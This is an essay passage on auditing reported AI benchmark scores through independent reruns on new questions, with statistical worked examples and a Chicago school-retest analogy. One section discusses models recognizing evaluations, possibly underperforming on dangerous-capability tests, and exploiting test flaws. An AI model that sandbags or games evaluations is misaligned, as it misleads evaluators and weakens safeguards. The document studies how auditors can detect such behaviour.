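Costs also differ, because each class in Chicago needed its own visiting staff, whereas auditors can write 500 new questions for a benchmark and give them to every model. Writing the questions may often cost more than running one more model, although long programming tasks are expensive to run. It might therefore make sense for auditors to use flags mainly to pick benchmarks, and then rerun every major model on those. This would also give them more controls for the same money.

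A developer can refuse to provide the model version or settings that produced its score, just as some Chicago principals refused retests. Auditors should report such a result as unchecked instead of dropping it.

### Conditions for the rerun

A spot check needs new questions, because rewording the old ones isn't enough. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) invented 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that determined which was right. He trained two copies of each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, giving each copy the facts for half of the tasks. A copy scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than the other copy of the same model on tasks whose facts it had seen. When he reworded or restructured the tasks, the advantage was still 2.8 to 10.3 points. Real benchmarks usually contain questions that a model can work out without having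 seen the answer, so the effect there could be quite different.

The best parallel form would come from a single pool of questions. If a benchmark's developers wrote 1,000 questions and published 500 chosen at random, the 500 they held back would differ in difficulty only by chance. Auditors of an existing benchmark have to look for comparable questions elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tried this with SWE-bench Verified, pairing its programming problems with other bug fixes of similar size from the same software projects, made within a year of each other. They then asked two models to name the files that each fix had changed. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71 percent of the benchmark problems and 61 percent of the matched ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 64 and 57 percent.

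GPT-4.1's 10-point gap is in the direction one would expect from memorization, but with only 100 usable pairs, its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −3 to +23. Nearly half of the original 199 pairs were unusable because the bug description gave away the answer. By a rough calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10-point gap would require about 350 usable pairs. The matched problems were also public, so the models may have seen them too.

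New questions stop being new once a tester uses them, because querying a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. A program at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses part of this problem through voluntary tests on unseen data in an isolated environment, which began in July (NIST, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will start with models that handle images as well as text. It is a working example of secure questions and outside staff, but a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

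The auditors should test the version that customers can use and record its exact name, the test date and how they accessed it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found, for one family of models, that results could depend on whether questions went through the chat page or the programming interface, and on whether web search was on. It also notes that companies update their systems between numbered releases without telling the public.

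The agreed setup has to cover the harness, the tools, the computing allowed per question and the number of attempts. It should also cover details that look trivial, such as the rule the software uses to extract the final answer from a model's reply. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) shows how to calculate, from replies already collected, an upper limit on how much a different rule could change the score.

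Hardware can also affect results. Some benchmarks ask a model to make a program run faster, and include sample solutions that do so. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the sample solutions of three such benchmarks on several machines. The solutions still met the benchmark's own standard on 39 of 102 tasks in the first, 11 of 140 in the second and 411 of 498 in the third. A model's score on the second benchmark could therefore fall sharply on a rerun without any cheating. Auditors can detect this by rerunning the sample solutions alongside the models.

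Official guidance is still limited. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover how to interpret results or the problems particular to testing AI agents. A spot check would need rules for both.

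### When a model recognizes the test

The closest AI parallel to children who try less on a retest is a model that behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary use in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

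This evidence is about whether models recognize tests, and it doesn't show that they lower their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Recognizing a test also wouldn't by itself create a gap between the developer's run and the auditor's, since both are tests. A gap would appear only if the model could tell the two runs apart or reacted differently to the new questions.

Misleadingly low scores are more worrying than inflated ones. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, a low score can let a developer skip some expensive safeguards. If the model underperforms whenever it recognizes a test, a rerun would produce another low score. For these tests, auditors should check whether scores are too low, for example by giving the model more attempts and better tools and seeing whether it improves much more than comparable models.

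Control classes accounted for low effort on the Chicago retests because children in suspected and unsuspected classes probably reacted in similar ways. Control models may not do the same for AI spot checks, because models differ in how well they recognize tests. Even ranking models by this ability is difficult. In EvalDetectBench, the ranking could change depending on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use, and prompts that drew out the ability in one model could leave another doing no better than chance.

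Auditors can at least read the transcripts for remarks about being tested, and for refusals and unusually short attempts, which are like blanks on an answer sheet. The transcripts would also show whether a model had exploited a flaw in the test, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. But companies often hide a model's reasoning from customers, so auditors would probably need the developer's help to see it.

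### An invented example

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 80 percent on a 500-question benchmark. Auditors give the released model 500 new questions, and it scores 72 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.72 × 0.28/500) = 0.027,

or 2.7 points. The 8-point gap is 3.0 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 700 tries.

Now suppose that four control models fell by an average of 3 points on the same new questions. The excess drop is 5 points, or 1.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 30 tries. How strong the evidence looks depends on several further choices:

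| Assumption | Excess drop | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8 points | 3.0 |
| Controls fell 3 points | 5 points | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for error in the four controls' average | 5 points | 1.7 |
| Controls fell from 60 to 57 percent, and the comparison uses odds | 6 points | 2.2 |
| 2 of the 8 points came from the setup | 3 points | 1.1 |

The third row assumes the controls' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because every model took the same questions, and an unusually hard set would lower all the scores. The comparison cancels out some of this shared error, so the true error is probably smaller than the row shows.

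The fourth row allows for the fact that harder questions lower some models' scores by more points than others. A fall from 60 to 57 percent multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.88. The same change in odds would lower an 80 percent model to 78, so difficulty accounts for 2 points of its drop and 6 are unexplained. That puts the result just past two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion, although nothing about the model has changed. The auditors should therefore choose their method before they see the scores. NIST recommends statistical models of this general kind, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, and has tried them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks.

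The last row uses a check that wasn't possible in Chicago. Children would remember the questions if they took the same test twice, but a released model normally learns nothing from being run, so the auditors can also give it the original 500 questions. If it scores 78 percent on them, 2 points of the gap came from the version or the setup. Only 6 came from the change of questions, compared with 3 for the controls, so little evidence of memorization remains.

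An excess of 5 points is within the range LeakScale found for exposure to the answers, so the auditors would want to be able to detect it. For 5 points to equal three standard errors, each test would need about 1,300 questions. If the original has only 500, its standard error alone is 1.8 points, and by this formula no number of new questions would be enough. Many of the hardest benchmarks are far smaller, so a spot check of them could detect only gross inflation.

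The auditors would also be checking many results at once. If they reran 40 honest results and treated a drop of two or more standard errors as suspicious, about one would look suspicious by chance.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Chicago had almost 7,000 classes, but only a few companies build leading AI models. If a spot check used one control model from each of nine other developers, an honestly reported model would still have a 10 percent chance of its score falling further than all of theirs. Adding more models from the same companies would help less than adding the same number from new ones, because a company's models often share training data and methods.

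The controls may also be contaminated. Most classes in Chicago were honest, but public benchmarks are on the web, where most developers collect training data. If the control models had also seen the old questions, then part of their 3-point drop is inflation, and subtracting it understates the suspected model's inflation. Madhya Pradesh had the same problem, since there were few honest schools to compare with. A better control would be an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. Such models are usually weaker, however, so the auditors would have to rely on the odds comparison in the table's fourth row. If the original authors had split a single pool of questions at random, the auditors wouldn't need controls to measure the difference in difficulty.

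The other large difference is access. Chicago's school district could send its staff into almost any school. Without the developer's cooperation or legal powers, AI auditors can run only what a paying customer can, and the developer may have withdrawn the model before they test it.

### What a drop would show, and the developer's reply

If the released model scores lower than reported on the original questions, either customers aren't getting the system that earned the advertised score or the test setup was different. If it matches its reported score on those questions but drops much more than the controls on new ones, the reported result overstates how well it handles questions of that kind. Contamination is a likely cause, but so is heavy practice on that benchmark's style, like drilling a class in computation. Neither result shows what was in the training data or that anyone intended to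 cheat.

If a model keeps its score when retested, that is good evidence for the reported result, within the margin of error. Retesting the random group would also show how much reported results are overstated on average. If the overstatement has a standard deviation of 4 points, 40 random results would give an average with a standard error of about 0.6 points. This average may be the most useful number the design could produce, and it can be reported without accusing any developer.

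Auditors make mistakes too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models and concluded that hidden details of the software could have produced its findings. None of their results passed all six checks they proposed. The study was small, but it supports giving a developer the model version, settings, transcripts and controls' scores before publication. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that auditors who flag contamination should record how often their method flags clean data and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training.

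The developer should have a fixed time to answer, and the auditors should have to consider what it sends, as the court required ETS to do with what Dalton sent. The developer might show that network errors had counted as wrong answers, or that the auditors had turned off a feature its customers use. Zarzecki and colleagues regard open records of training data as better evidence than any contamination test, so a developer that can show its training data didn't include the benchmark has a strong reply.

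The developer should also be able to ask for a second rerun on another set of new questions, with an agreed number of attempts. Handing over all the questions from the first rerun would make them useless for later checks, so the auditors could release a random tenth of them and let an independent expert inspect the rest. If the two sides still disagree, the auditors should publish the developer's reply beside the two scores.
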